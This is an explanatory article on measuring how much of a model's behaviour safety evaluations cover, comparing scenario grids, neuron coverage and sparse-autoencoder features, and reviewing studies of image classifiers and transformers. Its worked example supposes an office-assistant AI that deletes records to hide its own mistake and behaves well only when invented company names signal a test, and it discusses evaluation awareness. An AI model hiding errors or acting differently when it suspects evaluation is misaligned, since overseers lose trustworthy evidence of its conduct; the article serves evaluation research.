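# Measuring the coverage of safety evaluations by a model's internal features

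## What coverage means, and how a complete scenario grid can miss a cue

A safety evaluation runs an AI model on a finite set of inputs and judges what the model does with each. For example, an evaluator might write a test suite of two hundred prompts in which a language model could leak a password or help someone build a weapon, then count the failures. Once the model is in use, people will send it a much wider range of inputs, so zero failures means little unless we know which situations the suite reached. Coverage measures this as the share of a stated set of items that the suite reached at least once, under a stated rule for what counts as reaching an item.

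Evaluators usually take the items to cover from a list that people write, often by crossing a few properties of the input, such as the kind of harm, the setting and the tone. A list built this way is a scenario grid, and the properties are its factors. Since 2017 researchers have also tried taking the items from inside the model, by recording which of its internal parts the tests activate. If that worked, it could reveal a gap in a test suite even when nobody had thought of the missing situation. Software engineers tried much the same thing on ordinary programs decades earlier, and their definitions and their disappointing results are both relevant here.

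### Three choices behind one percentage

ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, defines coverage as the percentage of specified "coverage items" that a test suite has exercised. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) more generally defines a measure of test adequacy as a function that takes a program, its specification and a set of tests, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

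To get such a number, someone has to fix a set of coverage units $U$, a rule $r(u,x)$ that equals 1 when test $x$ reaches unit $u$ and 0 otherwise, and the fraction to report. For a test suite $T$ the usual fraction is

$$\text{coverage}(T)=\frac{\text{number of units } u \text{ in } U \text{ with } r(u,x)=1 \text{ for at least one } x \text{ in } T}{\text{number of units in } U}$$

The same formula serves for very different things.

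| Coverage unit | A test reaches the unit when | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Line of code | the program executes that line during the test | share of lines executed |
| Cell of a scenario grid | the prompt has that cell's combination of values | share of cells with a prompt |
| Neuron | the neuron's output exceeds a threshold | share of neurons that some test activates |
| Learned feature | the feature's activation exceeds a threshold | share of features that some test activates |

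Zhu and colleagues distinguish coverage criteria whose units come from the specification, meaning what people want the software to do, from those whose units come from the program itself. A scenario grid is the first kind, while criteria that count neurons or learned features are the second.

Testers have to check the model's outputs, but, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the results do not affect the coverage figure. A suite can reach every unit while the scorer misses every failure. In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart hoped for a criterion under which passing an adequate suite would imply that a program had no errors. No computable criterion meets their conditions, and testers have used approximations since.

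### What there is to count inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long. A neuron is a small unit in a layer that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs one number. The earliest coverage measure for neural networks treated neurons as the counterpart of program statements. According to Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, it counted a neuron as activated when its output passed a fixed threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75, and reported the share of neurons that were activated.

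Neurons are awkward units of coverage, though, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A test with one Korean sentence would count this neuron as covered, even if it included none of the other three kinds of text.

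The common explanation is that models store concepts in combinations of neurons. A token's $d$ activations at a given layer are the coordinates of a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space. The point's position along the line can track a concept, such as whether the text is in Korean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the superposition hypothesis that a network can hold more such concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. Researchers who accept this hypothesis want a method that finds more directions than there are neurons.

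The most popular such method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Write $z$ for the $d$ activations of one token. The encoder computes

$$f(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,z+b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder turns the result back into an approximation of $z$:

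$$\hat z=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(z)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f(z)$ has $m$ entries, one for each SAE feature, and $m$ is much larger than $d$; OpenAI built an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. For example, the decoder might rebuild a token's activations as 3.1 times the "Korean text" direction plus 0.8 times the "question" direction, plus a constant.

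In the basic version that Shu and colleagues describe, training minimises

$$\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\lVert f(z)\rVert_1$$

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second adds up the entries of $f(z)$, so it pushes most of them to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between the two. Training does not specify which concepts the SAE should find. The features are labeled afterwards, usually by another language model that reads the texts on which each feature fires most strongly. *Mood Matters* (2026) cautions that some learned features may have no clear interpretation.

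Counting features also requires a rule for when a feature is active. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses a simple threshold, so feature $i$ is active on text $x$ if its activation $g_i(x)$ is greater than $\delta$. The missing set is the features that no text in the collection activates. Since an SAE gives a value for every token, the tester must also decide how to get one value per prompt, for instance by taking the maximum. The type of SAE also matters. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* (2026) keeps only the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can go from "reached" to "not reached" merely because other features fire more strongly on the same token.

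### Twelve cells, every one of them filled

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model working as an office assistant will delete records to hide its own mistake. The evaluator varies three factors: the setting (a hospital, a bank or an electricity supplier), the stakes (low or high), and whether a manager reviews the assistant's log. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells, and the evaluator writes one prompt for each. Grid coverage is 12 of 12, and the model never deletes a record.

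Each prompt also names a company, and the evaluator made up all the names to avoid involving a real business. Suppose the model treats a made-up company as a sign that the whole situation is fictional, and behaves well for that reason. With real company names, it would delete the records whenever the stakes are high and nobody reviews the log, which is the case in 3 of the 12 cells, one for each setting. The evaluator has therefore missed three failures and recorded none.

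The made-up name is a spurious cue, a property of the test inputs that changes the model's behaviour although the evaluator did not mean to test it. Such a cue can be subtle, and it need not identify tests perfectly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can condition its behaviour on any systematic correlation between the inputs and the evaluation setting, including regularities in the structure of prompts. A cue that is constant across the suite is particularly hard to catch, because comparing the 12 results with one another cannot reveal its effect.

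Real suites have this problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which tested a model from Anthropic alongside others, every evaluation ran in a simulated environment, and most of the models considered in a majority of samples whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. The direction of the error is not obvious either. The investigators point out that a model that spots a simulation might misbehave more than it would in real use, while a model that recognises an alignment test might misbehave less. (This recognition goes by the name of evaluation awareness. The scoring rule in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives at least 7 points out of 10 for it when a model remarks, unprompted and with reasons, that it is in a fictional scenario.)

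Now give the evaluator of the office assistant an SAE, and suppose six of its features bear on these prompts.

| SAE feature | Tests with it present | Tests with it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 4 | 8 |
| Banking | 4 | 8 |
| Electricity supply | 4 | 8 |
| High stakes | 6 | 6 |
| Someone is watching | 6 | 6 |
| Fictional scenario | 12 | 0 |

Under the rule in the previous section, a feature counts as covered once any test activates it. This presence-only coverage is 6 of 6 here, and the feature that matters most looks like the best-tested, with 12 activations. Measuring coverage by the model's internal features instead of the grid has therefore not helped.

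Two-sided coverage keeps the same units but counts a feature only if it is present in at least one test, with $g_i(x)>\delta$, and absent in at least one, with $g_i(x)\le\delta$. By that rule the suite covers 5 of the 6 features, all except "fictional scenario". Line coverage and branch coverage in programming differ in a similar way. If a program executes an instruction when a condition holds, and does nothing otherwise, then one test in which the condition holds will execute every line. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition fails.

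The list of features that fire in every test is more useful to the evaluator than the coverage percentage. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, one missing side would lower coverage by less than 0.01 percentage points. Most SAE features are inactive on most texts, so the list should be short compared with the dictionary. Someone still has to read it, because it will also contain harmless entries, such as a feature for English prose in a suite written in English. The list will not show the problem if the dictionary has no feature for fictional scenarios, or if it splits the concept over several features, none of which fires in every test.

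One extra prompt with a real hospital, low stakes and a manager who reads the log would bring two-sided coverage to 6 of 6, but the model would still pass, because it fails only when a real company, high stakes and no review occur together. Running all 12 situations with both kinds of name gives 24 tests, three of which expose the failure. With many factors, repeated doubling soon produces too many tests to run, so testers use covering arrays, which are smaller plans that include every combination of values for any small set of factors.

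It can also be hard to know what to vary. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that several properties of a scenario could lead a model to recognize a test. The institute collected tasks from its staff's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare with its test scenarios. Ordinary use is a natural place to look for inputs where a test-related feature is absent.

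### The case for looking inside, and the case against

An evaluator who had thought of company names could have added them as a fourth factor. The grid would then have had 24 cells, the suite would have filled only 12, and the gap would have been obvious without an SAE. The argument for using internal features therefore applies to factors that evaluators don't think of.

There is good reason to expect such factors, because networks often categorise things differently from people. Sharkey and colleagues give some examples. Image models rely on texture more than people do, and may recognise an elephant by its hide more than by its shape. One model identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a spurious cue in the training photographs. A small language-model-like network learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers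 understood only after examining the network's internals. A person drawing up a test plan for fish recognition would list species, lighting and angle, but probably not fingers.

The case against relying on coverage starts from the fact that tests can run code without checking what it does. In software, a method is a named block of code. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) examines methods that run during the tests even though no test fails when an engineer deletes everything inside them. Increment's *Testing beyond coverage* gives an example from Jitsi Meet, a videoconferencing program. Eleven tests ran a method that looks up which server should carry a call. When the investigators replaced its contents with an instruction to return nothing, all 11 tests still passed. Coverage tools had counted the method as covered.

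A feature can be "covered" in this empty sense. It may fire on a prompt without affecting the model's answer, or it may affect a part of the answer that the scorer ignores. Sharkey and colleagues raise the related worry that SAEs describe a network's activations, while the mechanisms that turn activations into behaviour lie in the weights and need separate analysis. Two-sided coverage only partly answers the objection. It ensures there are tests to compare, but prompts with real and invented companies may also differ in other ways, any of which could cause a difference in behaviour. The closer analogue of deleting the method's contents is to suppress the feature inside the model, rerun the same prompt, and see whether the behaviour changes.

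### Four questions for any coverage measure

Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of neural networks and found no consensus on how to evaluate a coverage measure. Still, four questions come up repeatedly, and they apply equally to grids, neurons and SAE features.

Adding a test to a suite can never lower its coverage or the number of faults it finds, so the two will rise together as the suite grows, even if coverage is worthless as a guide. To try to separate the effect of coverage from that of size, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites for five large Java programs, in fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on, and measured how many artificially planted faults each suite caught. Among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only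 low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one that counts branches, did no better than counting lines. This is a reason for caution about the two-sided rule, which catches the invented company by construction, because a stricter rule does not automatically find more failures.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, object to the method because the correlation can't be high when almost every suite of a given size finds a fault, or almost none does. In one case from their data, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect the fault. A random suite a tenth the size of the pool will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, which alone caps the correlation at roughly 0.56, however good the measure is. They instead pick tests one at a time, keeping each test that adds coverage, and compare the result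 with the same number of tests picked at random. Across 231 real faults, the suites built for coverage were on average more likely to contain a test that found the fault. This comparison seems fairer, and it is closer to what an evaluator with a fixed budget wants to know.

Another question is whether a suite's feature coverage predicts the failures it finds. For safety evaluations, the answer has to come from the model's behaviour, such as harmful replies or deleted records. Showing that a new suite reaches more features, without counting failures, does not answer the question.

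Irrelevant inputs can raise a coverage measure. If someone added a Korean recipe, a tax form and a page of random characters to the 12 office prompts, presence-only coverage over the whole dictionary would go up, perhaps by a lot, but the suite would be no better at finding an assistant that deletes records. A useful measure should respond to relevant variety and stay roughly flat when irrelevant inputs are added. Checking this requires comparing suites of the same size with different contents, as several of the studies in Guo and colleagues' survey do.

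Finally, the units differ in who or what determines them. People choose the units of a scenario grid, while the network's architecture determines its neurons. Training produces SAE features, but people choose the layer, dictionary size, threshold and training texts, and Sharkey and colleagues note that different training texts lead to different features. People also tend to narrow the dictionary to the features they consider relevant. The six features in the table above were selected this way, and an evaluator who had never thought about invented companies could easily have left out "fictional scenario".

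## Neuron coverage in image classifiers: the first attempt and its critics

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, along with a tool of the same name as the paper for finding errors in neural networks, mainly ones that classify images or steer cars. Pei and colleagues observed that ordinary code coverage is nearly worthless for such networks. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, and almost any input runs all of it, but the network's behaviour depends on weights learned from data. In most of the systems they tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

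Neuron coverage counts activated neurons instead of executed program statements. A neuron, like a program statement, works on the results of earlier ones. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later neurons, so a test that leaves it at zero cannot reveal what it does. The comparison is weaker if the threshold for "activated" is above zero. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (a DNN is a deep neural network) that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction.

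To illustrate the danger of low coverage, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car, ordinary test photographs will probably never reveal it, because hardly any of them show a red nose. It's a good example of a hidden failure, but neuron coverage would miss it too. A photograph of a face activates the nose neuron and a photograph of a red car activates the other, so both neurons count as covered and no clown is needed. The failure depends on a combination, while neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time. (Later criteria, such as DeepCT, count combinations of neurons.)

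DeepXplore requires several networks that do the same job. It calculates how small changes to the pixels of an unlabelled image would affect the networks, then alters the image step by step to both make the networks disagree and activate more neurons. No human needs to judge the outputs, because if one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. Across 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the tool found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly turned left on a picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The generated images also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random images.

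The tool clearly finds errors. It is harder to tell from these figures how much counting neurons contributed, because the search was looking for disagreement directly. Pei and colleagues expected that high coverage alone might not trigger many errors. They included coverage so that the search wouldn't keep finding the same underlying fault in different forms.

### Three formulas and a network with four neurons

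Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $a_n(x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on test $x$, and $t$ the threshold. The neuron coverage of a test suite $T$ is

$$\text{NC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{n\in N: a_n(x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}\right|}{|N|}$$

This treats an output barely above the threshold the same as one a hundred times larger. In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria under the name DeepGauge. For k-multisection coverage, the tester first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron. The tester then divides that range into $k$ equal sections $S_{n,1},\dots,S_{n,k}$ and counts the sections that the suite reaches:

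$$\text{KMNC}(T)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}\left|\{j: a_n(x)\in S_{n,j}\text{ for some }x\in T\}\right|}{k\,|N|}$$

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) gives a stricter version, which counts a neuron as covered only when the test suite has reached all of its sections.

Top-k coverage ignores the size of the outputs and looks at their ranking. If $\text{top}_k(x,l)$ is the set of the $k$ neurons in layer $l$ with the highest outputs on test $x$, then

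$$\text{TKNC}(T)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{l}\text{top}_k(x,l)\right|}{|N|}$$

DeepGauge also includes two criteria for extreme neuron outputs. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range seen in training, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above that range.

Suppose a single layer has four neurons, A to D, whose activations each ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data. The threshold is 1, each neuron's range is split into four sections, and top-k coverage counts only the most active neuron.

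| Neuron | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Above 1 in some test | Sections reached | Highest in some test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | yes | 2 of 4 | yes |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 | yes | 2 of 4 | no |
| C | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | yes | 2 of 4 | no |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 1 of 4 | no |

Neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%. K-multisection coverage is 7/16, or 44%. Under the stricter rule it would be 0%, because no neuron has all four sections filled. Top-k coverage is 1/4, or 25%. The same three tests therefore score between 0% and 75%, depending on the rule.

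Neuron A is above the threshold in every test, like the "fictional scenario" feature in the office-assistant example, so neuron coverage counts it as covered. K-multisection coverage does leave A's two lower sections empty, but in a real network those two would be hard to spot among thousands of other empty sections.

### How few images it takes

Neuron coverage is very easy to maximize. According to an often repeated figure, 25 random inputs bring it close to 100%. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, credit this to Sun and colleagues. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) adds that the inputs were images drawn at random from the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and that the network was a classifier of those digits. The current text of Sun and colleagues says only that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100%.

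The number 25 doesn't hold in every case. When Sekhon and Fleming tested three small digit classifiers with a threshold of 0, ten random inputs reached only 30.5% of the neurons on average. On one classifier, however, two generated inputs were enough to reach 100%, because most inputs activated every neuron. More seriously, Sekhon and Fleming kept finding misclassified images long after reaching full coverage, and a tester who stopped at that point would have missed them.

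A higher threshold delays saturation, but the result then depends heavily on which threshold the tester picks. Yuan and colleagues measured this on BigGAN, an image-generating network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a threshold of 0.25, a suite of 32,000 inputs from all ten classes covered 99.97% of the neurons, and a suite of 3,200 inputs from a single class covered 99.95%. A tester could not tell from these figures that the second suite lacked nine of the ten classes. At a threshold of 0.75 the gap was much clearer, 86.66% against 76.90%, but the definition of neuron coverage gives no reason to choose 0.75.

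Sun and colleagues responded to saturation with criteria that are harder to satisfy. Their main one, sign-sign coverage, applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if the first neuron is active in one test and inactive in the other, the second neuron also switches, and no other neuron in the first neuron's layer does. The idea comes from a standard for safety-critical aviation software, which requires testers to show that each condition independently affects a decision. Sign-sign coverage partly answers the objection that a test can activate something without checking what it does.

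On ten small digit classifiers, their test generator covered between 86.7% and 100% of the pairs. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs exposed adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after a change too small to matter to a person. But the method shows only that one neuron affects another in the next layer, not that it affects the network's answer. It also scales badly, and Yuan and colleagues left it out of their comparison because modern networks have too many neurons to compute it feasibly.

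### Coverage, robustness and errors found

The largest early critical study is Dong, Liu and colleagues' *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 14 network designs. They then attacked each classifier with three methods for making adversarial examples and retrained it separately on each resulting set, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. For these networks they computed 25 measures, including eight kinds of coverage and two kinds of robustness. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

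One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image must be altered before the network's answer could change. Dong and colleagues compared it with coverage using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the networks in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For neuron coverage the correlation was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the other robustness measure, a bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Of the other coverage criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, but the correlation was weak and appeared on only one of the two image collections.

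Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. Their result is good evidence against treating high coverage as a guarantee of robustness. It doesn't show whether a test suite with higher coverage finds more errors in a given network. Coverage figures from different network designs may also not be comparable, and Dong and colleagues found that one family of designs often showed the opposite correlations to the rest.

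Testers hoped to make networks more robust by generating inputs that raise coverage and adding them to the training data. The second part of the study is closer to this use. Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial images raised coverage with how much retraining on them improved robustness, and found no positive correlation for any criterion.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, reaches a harsher conclusion about the tests themselves. As Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images, and coverage can even correlate negatively with the number of faults found. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that the existing coverage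 criteria were also ineffective for a more modest use, choosing which of many inputs to run first.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues suggest a reason coverage could mislead. Criteria such as k-multisection coverage divide the space of possible activations into small regions, and adversarial examples turn up throughout those regions. Coverage is useful to the extent that one test can stand in for others that reach the same unit. If nearly every region contains inputs the network gets wrong, a correct answer on one input is poor evidence about the others in that region. Dong and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' finding as a possible explanation of their own results.

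### Replacing the threshold with covariance

In a 2023 paper at the software engineering conference ICSE, Yuan and colleagues accepted much of this criticism but thought a better measure was possible. In their view, the earlier criteria failed because they divided each neuron's continuous output into a few states and measured neurons separately, although the neurons in a layer work together.

They set out eight requirements. A measure should capture the continuous outputs of neurons, the correlations between them, how a layer's outputs are distributed, and how densely those outputs cluster. For practical use, it should also be able to draw on the training data, run efficiently as matrix operations, update with little computation as new tests arrive, and have no settings for the user to tune. They judged that none of 12 earlier criteria met all eight requirements.

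Their own measure, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses covariance. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Writing $\bar a_i$ for the average output of neuron $i$ over the suite,

$$\text{cov}(i,j)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\bigl(a_i(x)-\bar a_i\bigr)\bigl(a_j(x)-\bar a_j\bigr)$$

For $i=j$ this is the variance of a single neuron, which measures how widely its outputs spread. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances in a layer, divides by the number of entries, and sums over the layers. With $m_l$ neurons in layer $l$,

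$$\text{NLC}(T)=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\text{cov}(i,j)\right|$$

A suite scores well if its tests drive the neurons to widely different outputs.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether NLC responds to variety or only to the number of tests. They took 100 test images and made thousands of copies with faint random noise added. The table gives their results for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Each figure shows how much coverage a test suite added beyond what the training data had reached. The threshold for neuron coverage is 0.75.

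| Test suite | Neuron coverage added (percentage points) | NLC added |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 original test images | 2.15 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54 | 0.47 |

Neuron coverage is lowest for the real images and highest for the largest set of noisy copies, while NLC is highest for the real images. If the noisy copies are irrelevant to what the tester cares about, scoring them above real images is the weakness to look for in a coverage measure, and NLC has much less of it.

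Yuan and colleagues also tried adversarial examples. On the same network, examples from one standard attack raised NLC by 22.9, against about 1.0 for ordinary test images, while neuron coverage rose less for the adversarial examples than for the ordinary images. Boundary coverage also rose, but it seemed to respond to the alteration of the images rather than to errors. When they altered 1,000 images with another attack and kept only changes that did not affect whether the prediction was correct, boundary coverage still rose by more than it did for the full set of 10,000 ordinary images, while NLC rose by only 0.13.

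### How an extra test can lower the score

The list of eight requirements leaves out monotonicity and order independence, two properties that software testers usually take for granted. Monotonicity means that if suite $X$ is part of suite $Y$, the coverage of $X$ is no higher than the coverage of $Y$. Order independence means that running the same tests in a different order gives the same coverage. Kim and colleagues show that NLC lacks both properties, which any measure that counts the units reached at least once would have.

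A layer with two neurons is enough to see why. Suppose the first test gives outputs of 0 and 0, and the second gives 8 and 4. The average outputs are 4 and 2, the variances are 16 and 4, and the covariance is 8, so

$$\text{NLC}=\frac{16+8+8+4}{4}=9$$

Now add a third test with outputs of 4 and 2. The averages stay the same, but the new test lies exactly on them, so the spread shrinks. The variances become 32/3 and 8/3, the covariance becomes 16/3, and

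$$\text{NLC}=\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{32}{3}+\frac{16}{3}+\frac{16}{3}+\frac{8}{3}\right)=6$$

The third test might be the only image that the classifier gets wrong. In that case the score would fall by a third just as the suite found its first error.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when a new test raises it. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the order above, the score goes to 9 after the second test, and the third has no effect. If the test with outputs of 4 and 2 comes second instead, the score is 2.25 after two tests and 6 after all three. The program keeps every test because the score rose each time, so the same three tests end with a score of 6 instead of 9.

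Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and recomputed NLC to measure how much the order of the inputs affects the score. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A tester comparing two suites with similar scores could therefore rank them wrongly because of file order.

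NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot convert it to a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues also object that adding up absolute values loses most of the structure that covariance was supposed to capture, since layers with quite different patterns of correlation can get the same total. When the scores are summed over layers, the last layer contributes more than 89% of the total in every network they examined.

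They suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix as a better summary because it reflects the volume the outputs fill, but concede that it would not solve the main problems. The determinant is also always zero when a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons, so a suite of two hundred prompts would score zero on a layer with thousands of neurons.

### A disputed ranking, and what is left

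Kim and colleagues also question the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues had no independent measure of how good a test suite was, so they assumed a ranking and checked which coverage criteria matched it. A criterion had to score the real images above the noisy copies, adversarial examples above ordinary test images, and the full test set above the 1,000 altered images with unchanged predictions.

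Noisy copies of an image look alike to a person but may produce quite different activations. Kim and colleagues compared the distribution of neuron activations on several sets of noisy copies with the distribution on the full CIFAR-10 test set. When they chose the 100 source images at random, the two distributions were close. When all 100 came from one cluster of similar images, the distance between the distributions was nearly 200 times as large. By this measure, the diversity of a suite of noisy copies depends on which images were copied.

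Ranking adversarial examples above ordinary images confuses fault-finding with coverage, which the previous section distinguished. A suite made up only of inputs that cause errors is excellent at finding faults, but it might reach few of the network's ordinary behaviours, so a sound coverage measure could give it a low score.

Kim and colleagues compared how well the ordinary test set and the altered images with unchanged predictions detected faults. They ran both on 101 mutants, which are versions of a network with a deliberately planted fault. The ordinary test set detected 44 and the altered images 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

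Despite this criticism, the table of noisy copies above shows that neuron coverage can rise a great deal when someone adds copies of the same few pictures. But the table can't establish that NLC measures the quality of a test suite, because that conclusion depends on the assumed ranking.

The review's criticisms leave one part of the case for NLC largely unaffected. Yuan and colleagues also used coverage to guide fuzzing, in which a program makes many random changes to inputs and keeps the promising ones. Their program started from 1,000 test images, changed them by, for example, rotating, blurring or brightening them, and kept a new image if it raised the coverage score and was not too different from the original. They measured success by the errors found, which doesn't require an assumed ranking.

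| Guidance, on ResNet50 | CIFAR-10: errors / images kept | ImageNet: errors / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC found the most errors, and its images were more natural than those from random changes by a standard measure of image quality. Neuron coverage found fewer errors than random changes did, though a larger share of the images it kept were errors. It kept so few because a count of active neurons does not rise when an image moves a neuron's output without crossing the threshold, whereas a continuous score rises a little with each such step. Kim and colleagues call this experiment properly designed and agree that NLC can be useful for generating tests, apart from the problem with monotonicity.

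Evidence supports using a continuous coverage score to steer a search towards new errors. For reporting how complete a test suite is, Kim and colleagues want units that a tester can count, with results given separately for each layer. Both the presence-only and the two-sided count of SAE features can meet these conditions. But neuron coverage can too, and the studies from 2019 and 2020 show that meeting the conditions guarantees little.

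The networks in these experiments were also small by current standards, with at most tens of thousands of neurons in Yuan and colleagues' study. Later researchers have had to test the idea again on the transformers behind today's language models. Kim and colleagues recommend judging any new criterion on test suites that each add tests to the previous one, and on a wide range of real or planted faults. They note that researchers evaluating coverage have so far concentrated on adversarial examples and paid little or no attention to ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong.

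## Neuron coverage in language models

The image classifiers in those experiments were small, and text differs from images, so the results might not carry over to language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately.

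Their main results are for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama 2 (7 billion). They trained the models further on tasks such as sorting news by topic, judging whether two questions mean the same, translating and summarising. They asked whether coverage responds to errors, reflects how varied a test suite is and how balanced its categories are, and helps to generate inputs that the model gets wrong.

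### What a transformer rules out

A tester measures coverage by running the model on each test, which any evaluation already requires, and recording which units are reached. Plain neuron coverage needs only one yes-or-no entry per neuron, but recording combinations of neurons takes far more. A layer with 4,096 outputs, the width of the 7-billion-parameter Llama, has 8.4 million pairs of neurons and 11 billion triples, and each triple can be in eight states. Ren and colleagues therefore left out the criteria that count combinations within a layer or paths through several layers. This is a real loss because counting combinations might have caught the clown with the red nose.

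They also dropped sign-sign coverage, which compares every test with every other, and top-k coverage, which sorts each layer's neurons for every test. They kept neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, the two criteria for extreme outputs, two versions of NLC, and causal coverage, which estimates which neurons influence which others. To save time, they ran causal coverage on only three layers.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, came up with a very different list. They kept top-k coverage but ruled out k-multisection coverage and the criteria for extreme outputs, because these need each neuron's range over the training data. Nobody can rerun a general-purpose model on all the text it learned from. Merely storing the activations for 8,000 queries took Zhou and colleagues 5.2 terabytes. Ren and colleagues had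 an easier problem, since each of their models had a specific task with a much smaller training set. Only neuron coverage and NLC are on both lists. (*RACC* (2026), which proposes a criterion based on safety directions, puts the number of neuron-level criteria that can be adapted to language models at five.)

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens to get one value per test. This makes the figures stable, but if a neuron responds strongly to one word in a long prompt, such as an invented company name, its average may fall below the threshold.

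### Harmless typos as a control

In text, an adversarial example is a small edit that changes the model's answer. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model compares two questions. Misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" flips its answer, but misspelling "How" as "Htow" does not.

The experiment started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and added an adversarial version of each. Coverage rose on nearly every criterion. On Llama 2, one attack raised neuron boundary coverage from 45.0% to 67.5%. Taken alone, this result would suggest that boundary coverage is excellent at detecting faults, and several earlier studies relied on this kind of comparison.

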